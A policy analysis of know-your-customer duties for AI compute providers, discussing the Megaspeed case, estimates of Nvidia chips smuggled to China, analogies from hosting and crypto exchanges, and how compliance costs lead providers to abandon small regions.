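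Small jobs are easier to move to permissive jurisdictions. A customer who needs 100 chips for a week would pay less than $7,000 extra, and many providers could take the order.

Distance is a weak obstacle to training, because a cluster exchanges little data with the outside world while it runs. The training data still has to reach the cluster, and in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Fortune (2025). This is inconvenient but costs little compared with the training run.

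Providers face much higher costs. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 48,000 H100s need some 67 megawatts, which few countries can supply at short notice. The provider also has to buy the chips and find a building for them, usually with borrowed money. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital’s data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, was trying to raise about $6 billion to expand into Thailand and at least $5 billion in loans for Malaysia when it removed a tenant suspected of smuggling. A company that depends this heavily on lenders has a reason to be careful about its tenants even where enforcement is weak.

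Displacement of providers appears mainly in where companies build next, and it is hard to measure. In India, for example, the large cloud companies stayed when the VPN sellers left. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The rise followed a series of arrests for chip smuggling elsewhere, which would fit displacement. But Malaysia was also building data centres, and every buyer had reason to hurry before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

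### What the law allowed before November 2026

When a customer rents compute abroad in its own name, the provider already knows who it is, so a customer check makes no difference unless a law forbids the sale. If the customer uses a subsidiary or a reseller as a front, a provider that traces beneficial owners may discover the real customer. The hardest case is a provider that itself moves to a permissive state, because the company that should do the checking is avoiding it. The chip seller, the landlord or the bank then has to do the checking instead.

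American law did not forbid all of this. The table sets out how it treated advanced chips.

| Conduct | October 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents chips that a foreign provider bought for its own business | Generally lawful, apart from certain end uses and sanctioned customers | Licence needed if the data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to such companies |
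| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary acquires the chips | Unlawful without a licence | Unlawful without a licence |
| A foreign provider acquires the chips on a Chinese company's behalf | Potentially unlawful without a licence | Potentially unlawful without a licence |
| Someone ships the chips to China under false papers | Unlawful | Unlawful |

A provider that rents out its own chips is hard to distinguish from one that buys chips on a customer's behalf. In both cases, the chips can be in the same data hall in Johor, with the same engineers logging in from China. The cases differ in why the provider bought the chips and who actually controls them.

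### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Four days is very little time to trace a company's owners, and C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of beneficial owners who may have ties to China. The company's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

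Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced most of them to the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Megaspeed put the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The newspaper noted that this was not necessarily illegal.

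Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They cover $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The largest entries include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Both involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that the total includes about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it should be treated with some caution.

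Both entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, a plausible price for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks, the 440 of them would hold nearly 32,000 chips with a combined TPP of about 1.1 billion, about 95 times the limit the United States set in November 2026.

It is uncertain whether these deals broke the law at the time. They amended an agreement to supply computing power, and a large customer may pay in advance to reserve capacity. But a deposit tied to a fixed number of machines could also mean that Megaspeed was buying them on Alibaba's behalf. The records do not name the final users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

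Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because Nvidia found fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than the company had imported. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to press reporting quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The missing 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

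Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays a claim, reported by Politico, that Megaspeed arranged for hundreds of thousands of advanced processors to reach China. That is more than the company's known imports, so the figure is either too high or includes chips that other companies bought. Two Chinese firms have installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, but that link does not establish that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

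The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that same month and interviewed Huang, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 17 months later. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred.

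The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in mid-November. Singapore is still examining whether the company broke Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore had earlier questioned Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

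The main lesson of the case for a KYC scheme is that little was hidden. Apex appears by name in Megaspeed's files, and its connection to Alibaba is publicly known. If Singapore had required providers to report their largest customers, its officials could have known about these contracts in 2024. They would then have had to decide whether to act, since renting to a Chinese company was generally lawful. A reporting duty would have helped more with the missing chips, because a provider that has to declare both its machines and its customers cannot easily explain why a third of the machines have neither a location nor a user.

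The blacklisting also leaves room for restricted activity to move to unlisted subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary does not automatically share its parent's restrictions.

### How many chips reached China

Other cases concern the chips themselves more than remote access to them. The largest is a $2.5 billion case that American prosecutors brought in March 2026. They allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed many of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly arrived there in April and May 2025 alone. The indictment does not name the company, but Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand*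 (2026) identifies it as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI programme. Bloomberg's sources named Alibaba as one of several suspected final customers.

According to the indictment, the company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. A seller that had asked to see the company's buildings and electricity supply might have noticed this. Under a KYC duty, a compute provider would make the same kind of check by comparing a customer's order with its stated purpose.

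On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user papers. An earlier case in Los Angeles concerns exports that allegedly continued from October 2022 to July 2025. In both cases, investigators pieced together what happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later. Ansari notes that export controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but provide no means of doing so. Singapore has brought a further charge over the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

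Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in how the two countries classify goods or record their origin could explain some of the $3.2 billion gap, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

To estimate the total, Epoch AI used two methods. One starts from the known cases:

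total smuggled = chips alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or the combined computing power of that many H100 chips. The share of smuggling that investigators have detected is largely a guess, with a median of 25 percent that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, the total smuggled would be below 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at a rate of 10 percent.

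The other method starts from the Chinese grey market and multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. Journalists have found dozens of sellers, but the volumes they report range from a few chips to thousands. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for chips that end users import without a dealer. The median estimate is 530,000 from the case-based method and 700,000 from the market-based one. Epoch AI combines the two, with more weight on the cases.

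The result appears below with two earlier estimates, one by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) and one by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

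The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI took parts of its market model from CNAS. Among the known cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89 percent, and no court has yet ruled on whether Megaspeed diverted anything. There is good evidence that smuggling took place on a large scale. The median estimate is much less certain, so a policy that depends on whether the true figure is 300,000 or a million has a poor foundation.

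The median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimates exclude the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which a know-your-customer duty for compute providers would cover.

### Hosting companies and crypto exchanges

The hosting industry has more experience with providers that choose where to be regulated. Some hosting companies ignore complaints and police requests to attract criminals who need servers for ransomware or fake shops. The industry calls this bulletproof hosting. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on one such company, the Russian firm Zservers, for serving the ransomware group LockBit. The sanctions could block payments but could not shut down servers. Within days, Dutch police took 127 of the company's servers in Amsterdam offline.

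After the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, on 1 July 2025, Aeza reappeared under a different name, moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, together with companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that had allegedly helped. The European Union sanctioned the host Stark Industries in May 2025, but Stark had begun to prepare before the decision. It soon continued under a new brand and a Dutch company, according to the security firm Recorded Future.

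These companies can move so quickly because they own very little. They need ordinary servers, rented space and a block of internet addresses, all of which they can replace in weeks. A reseller of AI computing is in a similar position, since it may own only contracts. A provider with 32,000 Blackwell chips can change its company name just as fast, but the chips stay in the same building, and the landlord and the electricity company know where that is. Sanctions against a provider therefore work better if they cover the site and the machines as well as the company.

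States have been uneven in adopting a customer rule for crypto exchanges. In 2019 the FATF extended the travel rule, which banks already followed, to these exchanges. An exchange that sends a customer's assets to another exchange must pass on the names of the sender and the recipient, though states may exempt transfers below $1,000. By the FATF's count in mid-2022, only 29 of 98 responding jurisdictions had written the rule into law, and 11 had begun to enforce it. In June 2025, six years after the FATF extended the rule, 85 of 117 jurisdictions had such a law, and more than a quarter still did not.

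The FATF calls the staggered adoption of its travel rule the "sunrise issue", because the rule takes effect in one country after another. In the meantime, a cryptocurrency exchange in a strict state has to send customer data to exchanges that have no duty to receive or protect it. It can refuse such transfers, but then it loses business to competitors that allow them. Compute providers would not have to share customer data in this way, because a training run does not pass from one provider to another. They would still lose customers to competitors in states that had not yet adopted a know-your-customer duty.

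Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, went furthest in seeking a convenient regulator. It started in China in 2017, moved to Japan, left after a warning from the Japanese regulator, and for years declined to name any headquarters. American authorities could still act against it because it had American customers. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. The Treasury found that it had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. India also used access to its market as leverage. In December 2023 its financial intelligence unit sent notices to nine offshore exchanges, including Binance, and asked the government to block their websites. Binance registered in India the following year and paid a fine of about $2.25 million.

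Sanctions alone did not shut down the Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept operating until American, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers in March 2025. Its business then continued on a new exchange, Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned that August.

The large states could put pressure on Binance because it wanted their customers. A data centre in Johor that rents its chips to Chinese companies may not need any American or European customers. But it does need further chip deliveries from the United States, and the weakest-link argument largely depends on how long it will keep needing them.

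### Is a scheme only as strong as its laxest member?

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the weakest-link idea its standard form in 1983 with the example of an island where each family builds the stretch of sea wall along its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so:

protection of the island = lowest effort by any family

For small workloads, one permissive state can nearly cancel the efforts of all the others. A customer who needs a few hundred chips can find them in dozens of countries, so strict checks in 40 states would probably not stop anyone who can rent in a 41st.

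A developer can move a large workload to a permissive state only if that state has enough chips. A training run that needs 48,000 H100s cannot run in a country that has 5,000. For large runs, the amount of computing power in permissive states therefore matters more than the number of such states.

Most of the world's computing power is outside states with weak enforcement. Since 2022, 72 percent of it has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, including chips in their foreign data centres. A US know-your-customer duty could still apply to those chips abroad.

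If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world total, the total was about 22 million at the end of 2025, and the 18 percent outside the United States and China was roughly 4 million. If a twentieth of those were in permissive states, those states would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four simultaneous 60-day runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many of these chips already have users, and they are spread over many buildings. Still, the concentration of compute in the United States and China offers little protection against runs of that size. It offers more against a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would need 480,000 H100s for 60 days.

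Ownership figures are also a poor guide to who can rent computing power. The leading AI developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues, so companies that might rent to others hold a great deal of capacity.

Concentrated supply also helps because a permissive state cannot build a large cluster without a seller noticing. Nvidia chips make up as much as two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). An order for tens of thousands of them costs more than a billion dollars. But Nvidia saw all of Megaspeed's direct orders and kept selling to it for about two years. The small number of sellers makes it possible to stop a permissive state from getting a large cluster, provided that the sellers, or the government that licenses them, are willing to refuse a lucrative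 customer. The American licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries moves part of that decision from Nvidia to officials in Washington.

Chips from outside the United States could remove this control altogether. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar figure of 4 percent for 2026 and expects 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory, and would reach about 11 percent if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes.

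Huawei's output is only a few percent of Nvidia's, but a single quarter of it might be enough for a 10<sup>26</sup> run. Google's AI chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia almost certainly sold more than that. Four percent of even 2 million would be 80,000 H100-equivalents. For now, Chinese buyers want more chips than Huawei can make, which leaves few for export. If Huawei exported large numbers of chips, a host state could ignore American conditions and still have a data centre industry. Chinese customers would gain little from this, because they can use Huawei's chips at home, but it would matter more to customers from other countries who wanted to avoid their own governments' checks.

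When training needs less compute, more providers can supply it. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The run took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> at which the United States once required reports. A cluster of that size has nearly three times the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), but any medium-sized provider could supply it.

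Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, performance that takes 48,000 H100s running for 60 days to reach today would take 6,000 running for the same period after two years, and 1,500 after three years and four months. The stock of chips is also growing, since new computing capacity doubles about every nine months. A duty that applies only to the largest runs can therefore keep a given capability out of permissive states for a few years at most. Lowering the threshold to keep covering that capability would extend the duty to more customers each year, and to more countries with enough chips to serve them.

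## How whole regions lose access through de-risking

When a KYC duty spreads to smaller customers and more countries, a bank or compute provider must decide whether to check each customer from a risky country or save work by refusing them all. Regulators call this blanket refusal de-risking. It shuts out many customers who would have passed every check, and they can rarely appeal, because a private company is usually free to choose its customers.

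### Why refusing can be cheaper than checking

Some of the cost of checking customers is fixed for each country, no matter how few customers a provider has there. Before a provider accepts its first customer from Tonga, its staff need to find out how companies register there, whether the register names their owners, and which sanctions and privacy laws apply. They have to repeat much of this work as the laws change. It takes about as long for Tonga as for Germany, where the provider can spread the cost over far more customers.

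A simple model shows the effect:

yearly profit from a country = customers × (earnings per customer − cost of checks − chance of a penalty × penalty) − fixed cost

Suppose a compute provider spends $500,000 a year to assess a country. Each customer there earns the provider $20,000, costs $5,000 to check and carries a 0.1 percent risk of a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty is $5,000, so the provider makes $10,000 per customer and needs 50 customers to break even. If the risk doubles, it makes $5,000 per customer and needs 100. At a risk of 0.3 percent, it makes nothing per customer and can't recover the cost of the assessment however many customers it has.

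A provider with 30 customers in this country has a 97 percent chance of getting through the year without a penalty, but it loses $200,000 on average. It cannot know whether the true risk per customer is 0.1 or 0.3 percent, and past penalties are a poor guide to the size of the next one. In June 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran, when the bank had set aside $1.1 billion for litigation (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, *Broken Relationships*, 2023). The previous record was $1.9 billion. A compliance officer who remembers such a case has good reason to assume the worst about a market that earns the provider little.

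Figures for the real costs are scarce and come mostly from the industry. TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking* quotes a complaint that compliance costs have risen faster than both inflation and the fees for the service, and adds that checking a small bank costs at least as much as checking a large one. In a survey by Borchert and colleagues, local banks that still had access to foreign correspondents' services reported that the price had risen by an average of 35 percent between 2017 and 2019, though that price covers more than compliance. In the model, raising the cost of checks from $5,000 to $10,000 per customer would double the break-even point to 100 customers.

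### The retreat of correspondent banks

The best evidence of large-scale de-risking comes from correspondent banks, which pass payments abroad for smaller banks. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements, tracked them through messages on the SWIFT payment network. The table gives some results from CPMI (2023).

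| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–2022 | Number in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −62.6% | 564 |
| Polynesia | −54.0% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | 1,596 |
| South America | −50.5% | 2,330 |
| Micronesia | −43.9% | 23 |
| Eastern Africa | −38.1% | 2,763 |
| Western Europe | −31.4% | 22,116 |
| Middle Africa | −20.9% | 711 |
| Northern America | −19.4% | 8,709 |

The committee counts a bank once for every pair of countries it connects, so the number of separate banks is smaller. The annual series ended with the data for 2022, but Smets (2025) still relied on it in *Cross-border payments*, a presentation for the Bank for International Settlements. The World Bank's *Safeguarding financial lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) reports a fall of 60 percent in the Pacific since 2011, double the world average.

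Percentages can mislead, because Western Europe lost a larger share of its correspondents than Middle Africa did but had so many that few customers would have noticed. The average Polynesian country could send payments directly to 27.5 countries in 2011 but only 14.8 in 2022. Payments to other countries have to pass through more banks, and Smets points out that each bank repeats the compliance checks, which adds cost and delay.

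The retreat of correspondent banks did limited damage worldwide. The IMF's *Recent Trends in Correspondent Banking Relationships* (2017) found that cross-border payments had remained stable and that the retreat had made financial weaknesses worse in only a few countries. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found that countries rarely lost all access.

In small states that depend on money from abroad, even a partial loss of access matters. Remittances equal 43 percent of Tonga's GDP and 30 percent of Samoa's, according to the World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024). In early 2024, migrants in Australia and New Zealand paid between 8.7 and 11.2 percent to send money to Samoa, Tonga or Vanuatu, against a world average of 6.4 percent. De-risking is only one cause of these high fees, since these countries also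 have little competition and underdeveloped payment systems. Sending $200 from the United States to Haiti cost 4.9 percent, although Haiti's government is far weaker than Tonga's. The fee is probably lower because so many more people send money there. Australia's financial intelligence agency had judged remittances to the Pacific islands to be low-risk overall, so the banks' retreat has raised costs for people who pose little danger.

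Money transfer companies have also lost their bank accounts. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* describes how nearly all American banks stopped serving companies that send money to Somalia for Somali-Americans. Some of these companies resorted to flying out cash in suitcases, which is much harder to trace than a bank transfer. Charities that work in war zones have similar trouble. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks, such as delayed transfers.

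De-risking also hurts exporters. Borchert and colleagues studied firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey, where only some local banks lost correspondents. Before the losses, exports had followed similar trends in affected and unaffected towns. Four years afterwards, affected firms' export revenues were 57 percent lower than those of similar firms, according to *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade*, an IPP Media column on the study. Some firms sold more at home, but others laid off workers or closed. The lasting drop in exports suggests that firms could not simply switch banks.

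### Regulation or profit

The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason banks drop customers. It also acknowledged that profitability depends partly on the cost of compliance, a point Rosenberg (2023) explained to other finance ministries in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*. The law firm Davis Polk objected in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that the Treasury played down soaring compliance costs and the fear of enforcement, which make some accounts unprofitable. Neither party is neutral, since Davis Polk advises banks and the Treasury helps make the rules that banks complain about.

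Surveys give each side some support. Borchert and colleagues asked 91 local banks in 28 countries, mostly in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and North Africa, why foreign correspondents had withdrawn. The most common explanation, at 37 percent, was too little business to justify the extra customer checks. Another 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules, and only 3 percent mentioned lower demand. But these banks did not make the decision to withdraw and may not have known the real reason. Rice and von Peter cite a survey of the correspondents themselves, in which about 40 percent named a change of business strategy, a third said that relationships were no longer profitable because of due diligence or other economic reasons, and 22 percent named compliance or reputation.

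The answer "too little business to justify the checks" concerns both regulation and profit. In the model, the same $500,000 cost rules out a country with 30 customers but hardly matters in one with 3,000. It is therefore more useful to ask which cost a government could reduce than whether regulation or profit is to blame.

Rice and von Peter found that a market's size hardly affected the share of correspondent banks it lost between 2012 and 2018. Countries with a long record of deficient money-laundering controls lost 25 percentage points more than the average, and corrupt countries also lost more. Countries with stronger growth and more trade tended to lose somewhat less. Rice and von Peter conclude that the retreat was "not indiscriminate". Their analysis is preliminary and shows only correlations, but it suggests that banks responded to risk, if crudely.

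The World Bank gives more weight to size in the Pacific, where it names small scale and stricter enforcement as the two main causes. The findings are compatible, because a small country has few correspondents, and losing half of them leaves it much closer to having none. None of the six Pacific states assessed between 2018 and 2023 achieved more than moderate effectiveness in supervision or in firms' own controls. The World Bank considers better compliance necessary but not sufficient, since even with good compliance a country like Tonga would still be a very small market.

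### Which regions depend on foreign providers

Computing power is distributed even more unevenly than banks. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the ones other organisations could use, and Africa and South America had almost none. New data centres have opened since, but customers in most of Africa, the Caribbean, Central Asia and the Pacific islands still have to rent advanced chips mainly from foreign companies, often in buildings on another continent.

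A country can manage without its own data centre as long as foreign providers accept its customers, and having one does not guarantee access. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have data centres in South Africa, but managers in the United States could close a South African customer's account as easily as a Kenyan customer's.

A regional provider would have an advantage in assessing local markets. Cassava Technologies, which has African roots, announced plans in 2025 for 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and another 9,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It already does business in African markets, so it bears much of the fixed cost of assessing them anyway. But it depends on American chips, and a chip seller could decide that Cassava itself was not worth checking.

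Customer size matters more in computing than in remittances. At the profit of 60 cents per chip-hour used in the earlier example of a fine, a customer who rents four H100s around the clock earns the provider about $20,000 a year. One who rents 1,000 earns it $5.3 million, more than ten times the fixed cost of assessing the country. A provider would be unlikely to drop a country that had even one such customer. De-risking would instead exclude the universities, hospitals and start-ups that need only a few chips and are least able to train a dangerous model.

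Customers in a region could lose nearly all access if the large providers all judged the region too risky. Providers may buy the same commercial risk ratings, and those ratings may draw on banking data that has little to do with AI. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) warns that automated screening in finance can mark whole regions as suspicious because of biases in past data. Compute providers have almost no record of proven violations that they could use to correct such a rating.

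### Cloud and AI companies that have refused customers

Technology companies have withdrawn from countries before, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because the law required it. In March 2022, Amazon chose to stop accepting new cloud customers from Russia and Belarus. In December 2023, the European Union banned the supply of business management software to Russian companies, and Microsoft suspended many of its cloud products for them in March 2024.

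American sanctions on Iran have led companies to refuse more users than the law requires. In July 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, restricted accounts in Iran because of the sanctions. It restored full service in January 2021 after obtaining a US licence, so the ban had not been absolute. A smaller company with few Iranian users would have had little reason to pay lawyers to apply for one. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack, which relied on internet addresses to decide which accounts to close, shut out people who had only visited Iran or other sanctioned places. It later apologised and restored many of the accounts.

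An Indian case is closer to the problems of a KYC duty. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff, and Microsoft soon restored the services. Microsoft had apparently decided that Nayara's ownership made it too risky a customer, although India had no objection. A start-up renting four chips could not afford to sue over such a decision.

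Some AI developers refuse to serve whole countries as a matter of policy. OpenAI began blocking API access from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic cited security reasons, and US law did not require the change. A company that de-risks is avoiding the cost of telling good customers from bad ones, but Anthropic was trying to keep these particular owners away from its models.

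There is still little evidence that KYC duties for compute providers cause de-risking. The US proposal of 2024 never took effect, and the rule of November 2026 is only weeks old. The VPN companies that removed their servers from India still served users there. Evidence from banking shows that the incentive to de-risk is real, but it cannot show how strong that incentive would be in a business with fewer and larger customers.

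The November rule does create one such incentive. The countries whose companies count towards the limit of 12,000,000 TPP include Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as China. A Congolese start-up with four H100s would use about half a percent of the limit. A provider that wanted to avoid the counting and the licence could refuse every customer from the listed countries, and it would lose almost no revenue outside China. The licences now required for deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries are a legal restriction, not de-risking, but a seller that avoided those countries altogether to save paperwork would be de-risking.

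### Remedies for exclusion

The model gives a rough idea of how much each remedy could help. The table shows what happens when one or two costs change at a time and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Left per customer | Fixed cost | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $500,000 | 50 |
| Simplified checks cost $1,000 | $14,000 | $500,000 | 36 |
| A safe harbour removes the penalty | $15,000 | $500,000 | 34 |
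| Simplified checks and a safe harbour | $19,000 | $500,000 | 27 |
| Ten providers share the country assessment | $10,000 | $50,000 | 5 |
| A threshold exempts all the customers | $20,000 | $0 | 1 |

A country with 20 customers still goes unserved when checks are cheaper and penalties are lower. To keep providers in the smallest markets, a remedy has to reduce the fixed cost of serving a country.

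A threshold is the simplest way to do this. If the duty covers only large customers, the provider need not study Tonga's company register until a large Tongan customer appears, whose business would pay for the work. Exempting smaller customers adds little security risk if the threshold is well below what training a leading model requires. Egan and Heim argue that even a Chinese company's use of a small number of advanced chips would not raise strategic concerns by itself. Sanctions would still apply to even the smallest customer, but a provider can check names against a sanctions list automatically.

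The main objection is that any exemption invites structuring, where a customer splits a large purchase across accounts to stay under the limit. The risk depends on where the limit is set. A developer who wanted 48,000 chips would need 96 accounts if the exemption covered up to 500 chips, and 12,000 accounts if it covered up to four. A low exemption is therefore fairly safe for training, provided that providers add up accounts with a common owner or payment source. It is less safe against misuse that needs only a few chips, but a KYC duty aimed at large training runs would not catch that anyway. The harder problem is that each time governments later lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, more small countries become unprofitable to serve.

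Simplified checks suit customers above the threshold who pose little risk, such as a public university with a known budget. A provider might accept a registration number and an official email address instead of tracing every owner. In February 2025, the FATF revised Recommendation 1, the basis of its risk-based approach, to require states to "allow and encourage" simplified measures where risks are lower. Supervisors should also take account of a firm's precautions so that they don't push it into doing too much. The FATF also stopped treating remote customers as potentially higher-risk where a firm has suitable safeguards. That change would matter a great deal for cloud computing, where almost every customer is remote.

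It is too early to tell whether banks will return to the countries they left. The changes bind governments, but a bank will use a simplified check only if it believes its examiners will accept that check. Davis Polk describes a gap between policy statements and what banks think examiners expect, which leads banks to spend heavily on formal requirements. The FATF (2026) has since admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer, so the excluded countries can be heard there but cannot vote.

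A safe harbour would protect a provider from penalties if it had followed a defined set of steps, even if the customer later turned out to be a front. It helps most where providers overestimate the risk, because it replaces a guess with a known figure. In the model, a country with 40 customers becomes profitable even for a provider that had feared a risk of 0.3 percent. But a provider with a safe harbour has little reason to look beyond the listed steps, and a skilled customer can prepare for them. The protection should therefore lapse if the provider ignored an obvious warning. An American safe harbour also would not protect a provider from a European fine.

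Narrower legal exemptions are easier to defend. In June 2026 the FATF changed its standard on terrorist financing so that sanctions would not block money and goods for humanitarian aid. A similar exemption could let aid agencies rent a modest amount of computing in sanctioned countries, for example to map flood damage.

Shared verification reduces the fixed cost because one organisation assesses a country or customer for many providers. Project Mandala, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements and several central banks, lets a bank check a payment once and attach a proof that the other banks can verify. Smets reports that it has worked for sanctions screening and rules on capital flows. Other attempts have failed. Pacific states began work on a shared electronic platform for customer checks but never completed it, partly because they could not harmonise their laws and data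 protection standards. Singapore abandoned a shared service for its banks in 2018 because it would have cost more than it saved.

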